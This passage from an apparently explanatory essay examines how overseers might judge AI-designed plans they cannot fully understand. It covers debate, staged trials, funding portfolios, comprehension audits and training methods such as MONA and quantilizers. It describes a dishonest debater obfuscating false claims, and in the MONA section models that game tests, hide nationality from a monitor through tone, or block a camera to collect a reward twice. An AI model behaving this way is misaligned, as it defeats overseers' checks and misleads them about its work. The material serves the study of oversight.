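Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and splitting them into narrower claims does not help. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The physics arguments were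 harder to tell apart from honest ones.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *X*, choose some claim *B* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

- *B* implies *X*.
- If *B* implies *X*, then *X* is true.

Together these prove *X*, and exactly one of them is false. The first is false if *B* is true, and the second is false if *B* is false, so an opponent who does not know whether *B* is true cannot tell which to attack. The debater can split both again, using new claims in place of *B*. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checked 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

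The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments are often long too, and a single error may invalidate them. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees complicated reasoning, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely, and another who insists that there is one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if many steps fail. Amplification has the same problem when a decomposition includes questions that the AI system cannot answer.

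For the bridge, the argument might have to cover thousands of combinations of wind speed, wind direction and traffic. Bob might know from how thin decks generally behave that at least one combination is dangerous, but be unable to find it.

### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new rules under which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and must say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgement shows how far off Bob was. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

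Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one point, and she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Bob can't doubt every claim, because Alice could then pick one that is plainly true and collect the reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who cannot find the bug but can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there.

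They proved that an honest Bob can, on average, hold off a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. The number of sub-claims per round has to stay small because each additional one multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by more than eight. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

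An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, however the mistakes depend on one another. The original version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects. The table shows the largest possible doubt about three conclusions when each sub-claim has a 2% chance of being misjudged.

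| Argument | ρ | Largest doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty claims must all be true | 20 | 40% |
| Most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them are favourable | 4 | 8% |
| A deck has three dampers and stays steady if any two work | 1.5 | 3% |

The drug example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who think it is reasonable to require stability wherever people's judgements are imprecise. The procedure rejects an unstable argument even when it is correct, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. A mathematical proof is typically unstable, because every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proof for such parts and debate for the rest.

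The authority could apply the condition to the design itself. An argument that the deck is safe in each of thousands of circumstances is very unstable. If the AI system added dampers, any two of which would be enough to keep the deck safe, the argument would be less sensitive to a single mistake, though someone would still have to show that two are enough. Without such a change, the authority may have to refuse a sound bridge.

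### Final questions that stay fuzzy

Both decomposition and debate end with a person answering a small question. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods assume one person can answer it clearly and correctly, even though some of the final questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experienced engineers might disagree about whether a small model in a wind tunnel moves as the full deck would, though that question is much narrower than whether to build the bridge.

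Debate can sometimes reduce such a question to a check that needs no experience. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge assessing a step in unfamiliar mathematics. If both debaters accept that one kind of object is unique and that a second is unique given the first, the judge can see that the second is unique without knowing what either object is. Similarly, an engineer could check that the wind argument uses the AI system's new quantity consistently, but this would not establish that the quantity measures steadiness. Irving and colleagues doubt that the approach works for concepts that people use informally and cannot define.

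Another reply is that splitting a question can help even if it does not remove the need for judgement. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting is useful when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in the research they study. Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, needs only a slight improvement, because training repeats the process many times and the gains accumulate. This accumulation is of little help to an authority that will approve one bridge once. But by splitting the question, the authority still learns which smaller questions its decision depends on, and it can take the one about wind tunnels to the people who have tested the most decks.

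If the judges all share a mistaken belief, consulting more of them won't help. Debate trains AI systems to satisfy the judge, so the systems learn any error that all judges make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their procedure does not solve.

### Ten studies that may count as one

Even correct answers to the parts can lead to the wrong conclusion if someone combines them badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is safe. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, one mistake in the theory could undermine them all.

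Invented figures for the bridge show how much this matters. Suppose the authority starts from a 10% chance that the deck is unsafe, the rate used earlier for first-of-a-kind structures, and runs ten simulations. A safe deck always passes, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing each simulation by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of an unsafe deck to about one in 90 million.

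Now suppose that half of each simulation's 20% chance of passing an unsafe deck comes from a model of turbulence that all ten use. If that model is wrong for this deck, every simulation passes the deck. One pass reduces the chance that the deck is unsafe from 10% to 2.2%, and a second reduces it to 1.2%. Passes from the other eight reduce it only to 1.1%.

An overseer who knows about the shared model can allow for it, but often nobody knows about it. AI systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes for reasons no one has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. They argue that existing methods do not combine such evidence satisfactorily, since debate, for example, usually treats a claim as a deduction from its parts.

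Debate has some ways to deal with claims that rest on a shared assumption. Barnes and Christiano had debaters give each probability on the assumption that their earlier answers were true, which shows when two claims are true or false together. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for combinations of sub-claims, and the corrected definition of stability allows for mistakes that are linked in any way. Bob can also challenge the shared assumption directly. But someone has to suspect the link first. If neither debater does and the judge shares the assumption, the debate will probably end in the wrong answer.

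The overseer could rely on fewer pieces of evidence, so there are fewer links between them to miss. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an AI system chooses the evidence, the overseer must trust its choice. They suggest research on having AI systems produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work, so that people can check those studies closely. For the bridge, a test that does not use the turbulence model would be far more useful than another ten simulations that do. If the test's mistakes were independent of the simulations' mistakes and it too had a 20% chance of passing an unsafe deck, a pass would reduce the remaining 1.1% to about 0.2%.

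## The view that plans should be judged by staged trials and many small bets

On this view, people who cannot judge a plan well should gather evidence about it in small steps and avoid risking much on any one judgment. The road authority would test a model, then build a footbridge of the same form, then perhaps a short road bridge, and decide after each trial whether to pay for the next. It would not need to settle the dispute about the wind argument. An overseer with many plans to choose from, such as a research funder, would also give small sums to many of them, because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

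This approach requires little judgement from the overseer. NASA's engineers did not have to understand why the evolved antenna had such an odd shape, because they could measure how well it worked. Trials also build up the record of cases that an outside view depends on.

### What a trial is worth

A trial is valuable because it lets the overseer abandon a plan at little cost. Suppose that committing to the bridge design costs £100 million and that the design has a 20% chance of success. A success returns £300 million and a failure returns nothing. These figures are new, invented and more pessimistic than the earlier ones. The expected value of committing, in millions of pounds, is 0.2 × 300 − 100 = −40, so without more evidence the authority should refuse.

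Now suppose that a trial costs 5 and is always right. Four times in five it shows that the design would fail, and the authority loses only the cost of the trial. One time in five it shows that the design works, and the authority builds it and gains 200. The expected value is 0.2 × 200 − 5 = +35.

Real trials sometimes give wrong results. If this one wrongly passes one failure in ten, the authority has an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of building a bad bridge and losing 100. That lowers the value by 8, to +27. Even a poor trial is worth paying for here if it passes fewer than about 44% of failures.

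If an undetected failure instead means a loss of 10,000, perhaps because the bridge collapses with people on it, the same 8% chance gives an expected loss of 800, and the value falls to −765. That is better than building without a trial, but worse than refusing the plan. To make the plan worthwhile, the trial would have to pass fewer than about one bad design in 230. To be 95% confident of that, the authority would have to run the trial on nearly 700 bad designs and see it catch every one.

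Adding stages can make up for an imperfect trial. Suppose that a second and a third trial cost 20 each, and that the authority pays for each only if the design has passed the one before. Suppose also that good designs always pass, and that each of these trials wrongly passes one bad design in ten.

| Trials before building | Value if an undetected failure costs 100 | Value if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
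| None | −40 | −7,960 |
| One | +27 | −765 |
| Two | +29 | −51 |
| Three | +25 | +17 |

With the smaller loss, the third trial costs more than it saves. With the larger loss, the authority should build only if the design passes all three. These sums assume that the trials' errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if, for example, all three trials used small models that leave out something that matters at full scale.

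### Routes for products without precedent

Regulators often have to decide about products that resemble nothing on the market. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can usually avoid the most demanding review by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale (the predicate). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that a device without a predicate automatically goes into class III, the strictest category. The maker can then use the De Novo process to ask the agency to classify the device by its actual risks. Since 2012, according to FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*, makers have been able to do this without first trying and failing to show equivalence.

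FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* calls for bench tests and, where relevant, clinical data. The maker must also explain why the controls that apply to all devices, alone or with special controls for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days. It can refuse if the risks outweigh the benefits or if the data are insufficient to judge this. The burden of proof is therefore on the maker, who can collect more data and apply again.

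If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) confirms that later makers of the same type of device can then use the lighter route. The agency also publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision. Basing many easy reviews on one difficult review is efficient, but it makes a mistake in the first review more serious.

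Aviation regulators write new rules only for the part of an aircraft that is new. When a "novel or unusual design feature" leaves its regulations without adequate standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue special conditions under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*. *14 C.F.R. § 11.19* defines a special condition as a regulation for one particular aircraft design. The conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. When Airbus applied to certify the A380-800, the FAA required the aircraft to meet the ordinary regulations as well as any special conditions.

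Special conditions can also become precedent. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, they apply to any model with the same feature that the maker later adds to the same certificate. By 2009 the agency was issuing so many special conditions and exemptions for light jets that it proposed, in *Certification of Turbojets*, to replace them with standing rules.

The road authority could copy this arrangement. Ordinary rules would cover the steel, the cables and the anchorages, and a special condition would require the deck to be as safe in high wind as a suspension bridge's deck. The engineers would then have a standard to meet, but they would still need a trial to show that the bridge meets it.

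### The TGN1412 accident

Someone has to be the first person to take a new drug. TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, which direct the immune system, without the second signal they normally need. The company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight with no apparent harm. The first human dose was 500 times smaller (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

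On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at a private research unit in a London hospital received infusions ten minutes apart, six of a trial drug and two of a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, and that all six men given the drug were critically ill within 16 hours. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

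TeGenero planned to stage the trial by enrolling 32 people in groups of eight, but the doses within the first group were too close together for anyone to learn from one man's reaction before the next man was dosed. According to Attarwala, the first man was already showing symptoms when the last received the drug. The blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results were not available as the emergency developed. Since symptoms appeared within 90 minutes, a gap of a few hours after the first dose would probably have spared five of the six men.

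Several reviewers had approved this timetable. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that the regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the intervals between doses, and that the ethics committee had not questioned a plan to dose eight people within two hours. An adviser had told the committee in writing that a dangerous release of immune signals was unlikely but that nobody could completely rule it out. The reviewers had therefore heard of the danger, but they did not ask whether the trial would reveal it in time to protect the next volunteer.

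The margin of 500 had come from the wrong comparison. Brown (2018), in *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, describes laboratory work from 2010 that found the likely cause, which is that one type of human memory T cell carries the receptor the drug binds to, while the same cells in monkeys do not. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* reports that the dose filled about 90% of the volunteers' receptors. The dose looked tiny based on the animal data, but a higher one would have had little further effect.

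An expert group under the scientist Gordon Duff advised that in similar trials one person should receive the first dose, followed by a wait long enough for reactions to develop, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. The revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), describes a much stricter sequence:

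1. The company chooses a first dose for healthy volunteers that should be too low to have the drug's intended effect, and sets a maximum that it may not exceed without approval.
2. One person in each group receives the drug before the others, usually alongside one who receives a placebo. The researchers wait and review the results before they dose anyone else.
3. The next group starts only after a review of the data from all earlier groups.
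4. Dosing stops at once if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction to the drug, or if two in the same group have severe ones.

The company has to write the stopping rules before the trial begins, when there are no results to explain away. Under the guideline, the safety margin should also be larger when the substance is more novel. Greater novelty therefore calls for a smaller first step, but does not by itself decide whether that step is allowed.

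TGN1412 later returned to trials as TAB08, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers had developed a laboratory test that could detect the dangerous reaction in human cells, and they started at a dose 1,000 times lower than in the first trial. Brown reports that no volunteer had an inflammatory reaction and that levels of the intended immune signal rose. An overseer who had permanently rejected the drug after the accident would not have learned this.

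### The cost of waiting, and harm that comes late

Staged trials take time, even when AI has sped up the earlier work. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls it potentially the first drug of its kind, so there may be no similar drugs to compare it with.

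The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients in China for 12 weeks, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the volume of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the trial split its 71 patients among four groups, several patients had liver injuries, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease.

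The next stage is longer. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that about 320 patients in the Phase III trial will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced the start of the trial in July 2026, so full results cannot arrive before the second half of 2027. AI may shorten the search for a drug, but it can't shorten the year of treatment needed to test it. If rentosertib works, people whose lungs are failing will have to wait at least that long for it, which is a disadvantage of staged trials.

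Another drug, the hepatitis B treatment fialuridine, shows why regulators accept the delay. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and a pilot study that gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers stopped the trial, but as Attarwala recounts, seven more patients developed severe liver damage and five of them died.

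The stopping rule took effect too late because the harm developed slowly and continued after treatment ended. A stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and for a plan without precedent nobody knows how long that is. The road authority would have the same problem with its footbridge, which could stand for five years even if its cable joints would fail after thirty.

### Spreading the stakes

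A research funder can take risks that would be foolish for someone with a single project. Suppose it makes 50 grants of £1 million, each with a 5% chance of a result worth £40 million. Any one grant will probably return nothing, but if the projects are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is only about 8%. The expected return is £100 million, and the funder cannot lose more than £50 million.

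Most funders do not choose grants this way. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, point out that panels usually judge proposals one at a time, with no target for how many risky ones to support. Panels also look for agreement, which counts against bold proposals because they divide opinion. The US National Institutes of Health has had four programmes for high-risk research, but they account for only about 0.15% of what it spends on outside research.

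Two changes to the voting rules would let more of these proposals through. In a partial lottery, the panel rejects weak proposals and draws at random among those that pass the quality bar or tie, on the assumption that nobody can rank the good proposals reliably. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy use versions of this. A golden ticket lets each reviewer fund one proposal per round regardless of what the others think. This assumes that one enthusiast may see something the majority has missed.

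Nobody yet knows whether either rule produces more breakthroughs. Franzoni and Veugelers cite simulations from 2026 in which golden tickets, and in some cases partial lotteries, reduced the disadvantage of novel proposals, but funders are still testing the effects in practice. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel* says golden tickets suit panels that can fund several applications and would be hard to use where only one can win. A road authority buying a single bridge would therefore find them hard to use, but a national government that builds hundreds of small bridges could reserve a few for unusual designs.

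People who are allowed to take risks may still take fewer than they could. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation ran a programme that let its staff fund risky projects without outside review. An evaluation found the programme highly successful at producing transformative research, yet staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

The best evidence for patient funding comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists long support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had short review cycles and renewal rules unforgiving of failure. A simple comparison would mislead, because the institute picks scientists who are already doing well. The study therefore gave more weight to the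 NIH scientists who most resembled the institute's appointees, and measured changes in each group's output over time rather than its level.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the institute's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and that their research moved in new directions. The investigators also had more flops, as Franzoni and Veugelers note, which one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. The study can't show which feature of the funding mattered. The institute's grants last longer, it doesn't ask for preliminary results, and it may choose people partly for promise that the statistics don't capture.

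This result conflicts with a strict use of staged trials. A funder that stops every project with poor early results will lose the ones that needed more time. Franzoni and Veugelers report a 2025 study of the NIH's most common type of grant, which found that renewal rates were 4% to 9.5% lower when the first stage had been riskier. They also think staging suits projects that can start small and have clear milestones, but that much of natural science needs expensive equipment from the start.

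Changing what the first stage measures could reduce the conflict. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) proposes small preparation grants that funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. A study that shows an idea to be hopeless would count as a success. So would a £5 million wind-tunnel test that rules out the bridge design, because it saves the authority £95 million.

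Early rewards can also distort decisions at later stages. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study of Dutch researchers whose applications scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, and better research did not explain the gap. If funders treat a first grant as a sign of quality, their later decisions may partly reflect the luck involved in winning it.

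### When one failure harms everyone

Small bets work for research grants because the funder can lose only the money it has spent. Making many bets protects the funder from bad luck, but if the projects could harm the public, each additional bet adds another chance of disaster. Suppose that each of the 50 projects also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public £1 billion, as the escape of an engineered microbe might. The chance of at least one accident is then about 40%, and the expected harm is £500 million, ten times the funder's expected profit of £50 million.

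Staging doesn't always help with this kind of danger, because the effects of some first steps can't be kept small. One volunteer can take a low dose of a drug without endangering the other seven, but a microbe that spreads may do as much damage after a small release as after a large one. Staged trials are safe only when a failed trial stays contained.

Spreading bets also helps less if they tend to fail together. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that a portfolio works only if its projects are not closely correlated, which is hard to establish across different fields. If one AI system proposed all 50 projects, they might share an error that nobody had noticed.

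The bridge is an intermediate case. A collapse would kill people but would not spread, and the authority could limit the damage by using the bridge itself as the last stage of the trial. It could open the bridge to light traffic, close it above a wind speed fixed in advance, and raise that limit only as sensors showed the deck moving as predicted. This would reduce the £10,000 million loss in the earlier calculation, but it would not help if the deck failed suddenly while in use.

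### When rivals react

Trials give clear answers about steel and drugs because neither reacts to the plan, but they can mislead when competitors change their behaviour to defeat it. Suppose an AI system advises a supermarket chain to cut prices by 10%, and the chain tries this in one town. Sales rise by 20% because the other chains do not think one town is worth a price war. When the chain cuts prices everywhere, its rivals match the cuts and the gain disappears. The trial result was accurate for the town but did not predict the effect of the full plan.

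A trial can also reveal the plan to rivals, who can then prepare for the launch or cut their own prices in the test town to make the results useless. Some strategies can't be tried at small scale, such as the hostile takeover that Green and Armstrong used in their forecasting experiment. A company can't learn how a board would respond to a full offer by bidding for a tenth of the target.

Go has fixed rules, so AlphaGo could play any number of practice games without revealing anything to its next opponent. A company or an army can run simulations too, but someone has to decide how the simulated rivals behave, and if those assumptions are wrong, the results will be too. The overseer of a strategic plan can still test the parts that do not depend on rivals, such as whether a factory can make a new product at the planned cost.

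## The view that overseers should approve only what they understand

On this view, the road authority should refuse the bridge until its own engineers can explain why the deck will stay steady in high wind. A successful trial of the plan or a debate decided in its favor would not be enough. The plan should wait until someone responsible for the decision can follow the argument for it.

The main reason is that approval works as a check only if the overseer would have refused some bad plans. Suppose that 10% of the designs that reach the authority are unsafe. If its engineers approve 95% of the safe designs and 95% of the unsafe ones, then 10% of the approved designs are unsafe, the same share as before the review. If they understand the designs well enough to approve only 30% of the unsafe ones, the share falls to 3.4%. The signature on the form looks the same in both cases. *AI Agents Push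 Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and argues that a person in the loop is useful only if that person can see into it independently.

The authority will also need to understand the bridge after it opens. If the deck starts to move in a way nobody predicted, someone has to decide within hours whether to close the bridge. Trials show how it behaved in the conditions tested, but an engineer who knows why it stays steady can also work out what has changed. In a similar complaint about AI-written proofs, leading mathematicians have said that solving a problem is not the same as understanding it.

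### How much understanding is enough?

No single engineer understands every detail of a suspension bridge, so this view needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that the standard depends on who needs to understand what, and for what purpose. It also separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system produces its outputs. The authority's engineers need to know why the deck stays steady, but they can approve the bridge without knowing how the AI system came up with the design.

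Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding of a task that a person must retain while working with AI for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to verify a result, reconstruct the reasoning behind it and recognise when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. Reading an explanation is not enough if the person could not reconstruct it under pressure. But the person does not have to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software developer can forget the syntax of a language, for example, but must still know how the program could fail.

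Lin and colleagues argue that this understanding decays when AI does the reasoning, and that oversight then tends to collapse suddenly. During routine work, the AI makes up for what the person has forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. More accurate AI doesn't remove the problem, because people get less practice when failures are rare. The decay is plausible, but the claim of sudden collapse rests more on reasoning about how emergencies differ from routine work. The bridge also poses a different problem, because the engineers never understood the wind argument in the first place.

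### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, turn the idea into a procedure for companies that use AI to develop AI. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, with no significant average gain in efficiency. They also measured code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, but a fall this large suggests that reviewers are reading less closely.

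The audit examines people instead of the software they produce. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did. The audit then has four steps:

1. The auditors study the work before they tell the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
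3. They question the team for perhaps ninety minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect.
4. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what the team understood when it approved the work.

The depth of understanding required has three tiers. The last column of the table extends them to the bridge.

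| Tier | What it covers in AI research | What it might cover for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the software, and the process followed | How the deck stays steady, and why the designers chose this form |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Results of wind-tunnel tests, including odd readings |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | How the AI system arrived at the design |

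After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

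Auditors can't examine everything, so the scheme relies partly on random samples. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, then *n* audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. The authority has only one bridge, so it would audit that without sampling. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each, which is a small expense compared with the cost of a bridge. No company has yet run such a pilot, so nobody knows whether two auditors would agree on a grade.

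A team could pass by clearly explaining a bad plan, because the grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. The limited tier also excuses people from explaining what nobody in the industry can explain. AI research needs this exemption because every team would fail without it. But a contractor could claim the same exemption for the AI system's new measure of steadiness, which no bridge engineer understands either. Under a strict version of the view, overseers would have to refuse the contractor's claim.

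### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act demands less. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
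- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of these duties requires the overseer to be able to explain why a particular recommendation is right. If the Act treated a bridge-design program as high-risk, the program could probably comply even if the engineers using it could not follow the wind argument. The duty on automation bias may also be weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes difficulties in enforcing the duty and argues that focusing on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. The rules have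 not yet been tested in practice. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into products from August 2028.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Another way to ensure that overseers approve only plans they understand is to train AI systems to propose only such plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to high rewards. It normally counts all the rewards that follow an action, so it can learn a long strategy that nobody understands. The strategy may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking.

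Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to leave later rewards out of the calculation. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The difference is in what the system learns to maximise at each step:

- Ordinary training: the reward now, plus the expected sum of later rewards.
- MONA: the reward now, plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

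A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer in advance. Training doesn't reward it for setting up a later trick if the overseer can't see the point of the setup.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings that each allowed cheating. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned lower scores in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

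In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

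The third setting was a simple grid on which a program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. A program that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view so that it could earn the reward twice, but the MONA version pushed in one block, as intended.

Both methods received the same feedback in each comparison, so the difference came from ignoring later rewards. The evidence is limited, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps and the third task was a toy. In a further experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of a model finish the job, and this change was enough to bring hints of nationality back into the rewritten applications. Approval therefore has to depend on how good a step looks beforehand, so MONA can't use the results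 of staged trials as rewards.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that just lists the expected answers. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. The system still benefits from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

### Staying close to trusted actions

Quantilizers instead limit how far a system can depart from what people would do. Jessica Taylor proposed them while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these by expected value and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

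Suppose the trusted distribution consists of designs by experienced engineers, and one in 10,000 has a hidden fault that would cost £1 billion. A design picked at random then has an expected hidden cost of £100,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the best 1%. In the worst case, the fault makes a design look better, perhaps because the design leaves out expensive steel, so all the faulty designs are in that 1%. The quantilizer then has a 1 in 100 chance of picking a faulty one, and the expected cost is £10 million. A program that always chose the highest-scoring design might pick a faulty one every time, at a cost of £1 billion each time.

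In general, the best fraction contains a share *q* of the total probability, so picking only from it makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore also at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times when *q* is 0.01. This holds even if the overseer has no list of possible faults.

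The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If one trusted design in 100 were faulty, the best 1% could all be faulty. The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many choices. After two choices with *q* = 0.01, a harmful combination can be 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

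Quantilizers limit novelty, whether or not the overseer understands the action. AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37, so a quantilizer based on human play with *q* = 0.01 would have played it at most 1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues say the move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. Both methods would therefore remove many of the plans that make this kind of oversight hard, including some of the best ones.

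### What refusal would cost

Using the invented figures from earlier, the new bridge is worth building if its chance of failure is below 22%. A rule of refusing every design that the engineers can't explain would therefore save money only if more than 22% of such designs would fail. Nobody has measured how well a lack of understanding predicts failure in bridges. The evolved antenna and the strange optics experiment worked, but people tell those stories because the designs worked, so they are little evidence of how often such designs fail.

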